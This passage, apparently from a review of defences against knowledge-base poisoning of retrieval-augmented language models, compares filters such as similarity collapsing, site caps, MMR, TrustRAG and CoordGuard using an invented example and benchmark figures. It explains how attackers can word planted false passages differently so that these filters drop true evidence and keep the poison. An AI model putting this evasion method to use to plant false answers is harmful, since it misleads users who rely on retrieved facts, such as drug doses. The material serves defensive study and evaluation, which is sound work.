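In this example with invented numbers, three true passages, T1 to T3, state the same fact and have a cosine similarity of 0.92 to one another. An attacker has planted two differently worded false passages, F1 and F2, with a similarity of 0.65 to each other. Each true passage has a similarity of 0.55 to each false one. Two more passages, N1 and N2, are on the subject but do not answer the question, and they have a similarity of 0.40 to each other and to everything else. F1, F2, N1 and N2 each come from their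 own site. The relevance scores, from highest to lowest, are F1 (0.88), T1 (0.86), F2 (0.85), T2 (0.84), T3 (0.82), N1 (0.61) and N2 (0.58).

| Rule, with five slots | Passages the reader receives | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | F1, T1, F2, T2, T3 | 3 | 2 |
| Site cap of one, true passages on three sites | F1, T1, F2, T2, T3 | 3 | 2 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | F1, T1, F2, T2, N1 | 2 | 2 |
| Site cap of one, true passages on one site | F1, T1, F2, N1, N2 | 1 | 2 |
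| Collapsing at 0.90, with refill | F1, T1, F2, N1, N2 | 1 | 2 |
| CoordGuard, no refill | F1, F2 | 0 | 2 |

Without any rule, the true passages have a majority, and a reader that votes would probably answer correctly. Collapsing removes two of the true passages and neither of the false ones, so the attacker wins the vote two to one. The refill does not help because no other passages in the pool answer the question. CoordGuard's formula scores the true group at 1.07 and the false pair at 0.62, so CoordGuard deletes all the true passages.

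The rules favor the attacker here because honest writers have no reason to vary their wording. Newspapers reprint text and specialists use standard phrases, while an attacker can write each passage to look different. The count of three true passages to two poisoned ones was meaningful only if the true passages came from independent sources. If they were copies of one agency story, collapsing them into one was correct. But the attacker's two passages still counted as two sources, because the rule could not detect that one person wrote both.

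Raising the threshold to 0.95 would keep all three true passages and restore the majority, but it would also let through planted passages with similarities between 0.90 and 0.95. Based on the earlier figures, the higher threshold seems to be the better choice for the E5 encoder.

The operator could instead exempt trusted sources from collapsing and from the cap. If T1 to T3 came from listed publishers, they would all stay. Researchers do not seem to have tested such an exemption. Anyone who could edit a listed source could plant several similar passages there, and the system would keep them all. Limiting each trusted source to two or three slots would reduce that risk.

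### Redundant true passages as protection

The example matters because repeated true evidence is one of the stronger protections measured so far. As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues added five or 30 correct passages for each targeted question in Natural Questions. They did the same for four other datasets, including BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and SQuAD, whose questions crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. The table shows attack success for the black-box attack from *PoisonedRAG* and for the stronger version of CorruptRAG.

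| Question set | *PoisonedRAG*, none added | 5 added | 30 added | CorruptRAG, none added | 5 added | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

Adding correct passages left fewer retrieval slots for poisoned ones. The benchmark appears to use five poisoned passages per question and five slots, so its retrieval score equals the share of slots filled by poisoned passages. For the *PoisonedRAG* attack on Natural Questions, that share fell from 96% to 48% with five correct passages added and to 19% with 30.

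The true passages also seem to weaken the poison that remains. Poisoned passages filled an average of 19% of the slots, about one in five, and the attack succeeded on just 3% of questions. In the controlled test by Li and colleagues, one poisoned passage in five misled the reader 48.4% of the time. The rates are not directly comparable, because 19% is an average and the studies used different readers and scoring. But a gap this large suggests that limiting an attacker to one slot helps much more when true statements fill the others. A rule that frees slots by removing true statements may therefore remove what makes the limit useful.

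On the enlarged collections, giving the reader more passages (a higher k) brought in more poison but did not make most attacks more successful. The two versions of CorruptRAG were exceptions when only five correct passages were added. Clean accuracy on the targeted Natural Questions also rose from 82% to 98%, which is unsurprising because a language model wrote the new passages to support the correct answers.

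Zhang and colleagues describe the added text as diverse and redundant, but they put the question at the start of every passage. The black-box passages from *PoisonedRAG* have the same form, and in a related test, Chen and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 between such passages for one question. A cosine filter might therefore collapse many of the correct passages and leave the reader with only one true statement, which is what made Natural Questions vulnerable. It would collapse ordinary *PoisonedRAG* passages too, so the attacker would gain mainly by varying the wording. The benchmark did not include tests of collapsing or MMR on the enlarged collections.

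It did test TrustRAG, whose first stage deletes suspicious clusters. That stage often removed all five passages even when every one was legitimate. In many settings, TrustRAG's accuracy was more than 20% below that of an undefended system with no attack, and the drop was especially clear on the enlarged collections. On the original Natural Questions, where similar true passages were scarce, TrustRAG raised the share of correct answers under attack from 27% to 68%. Li and colleagues found that its first stage lowered clean accuracy by only 2.9 points on that set. The filter can therefore reduce accuracy much more on a corpus that repeats its facts many times than on one with few similar passages.

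### Acting only on unusually tight groups

An operator can reduce these losses by acting only when the passages in a group are more similar to one another than legitimate passages usually are. The milder version of CoordGuard does this with a threshold, which it sets by scoring a set of unpoisoned questions. If the operator accepts interference with 10% of such questions, the threshold is the score that 10% of them exceed. Setting the threshold requires no examples of poison and no correct answers. The table gives the results with Contriever embeddings.

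| When the filter deletes a group | Clean accuracy | Attack success, exposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Score in the top 5% of clean questions | 33.0% | 44.4% |
| Top 10% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Top 20% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Lowest threshold that keeps clean accuracy at 30% | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| Whenever a group forms | 25.4% | 21.1% |

In a paired comparison, the top-20% gate lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.8 to a gain of 0.4, so the true loss may be close to zero. The gate did better than MMR on both clean accuracy and attack success. Clean accuracy fell further, from 32.5% to 29.1%, in the test where the poison also had to pass BM25 and the filter used e5. In that test, the gate lowered attack success from 51.3% to 33.3%.

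Li and colleagues also describe a version that controls more exactly how often the defense interferes with clean questions. The system compares each new question's score with the scores of 500 clean questions, counts how many are at least as high, adds one and divides by 501. If the result is no more than the chosen rate, it deletes the group. At a rate of 10%, it therefore deletes the group only when at most 49 of the 500 clean questions score at least as high as the new one. In the test, this version acted on about 10% of clean questions and 51% of attacked ones. Accuracy on clean questions was 30.8%, and the attack success rate was 32.5%.

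The stated rate holds only while new questions resemble the clean sample. Li and colleagues advise operators to recalibrate after any change to the retriever, encoder, corpus or number of slots. If the sample already contains an attacker's groups, those groups will raise the threshold and let similar attacks through.

The best setting also depends on how often attacks happen. Under attack, the top-20% gate raised the share of correct answers from 15.8% to 21.2%, a gain of 5.4 points. Without an attack, it lowered the share by 1.3 points. If only correct answers count, the gate is a net benefit once attackers poison more than about 19% of questions. CoordGuard with e5 and no gate gained 4.2 points under attack and lost 13.6 without one, so the same threshold is about 76%. Few operators face attacks on that scale, but this calculation treats an attacker's answer as no worse than any other mistake.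 Where a planted answer could cause serious harm, such as a false drug dose, a stricter setting may be worthwhile at much lower rates of attack.
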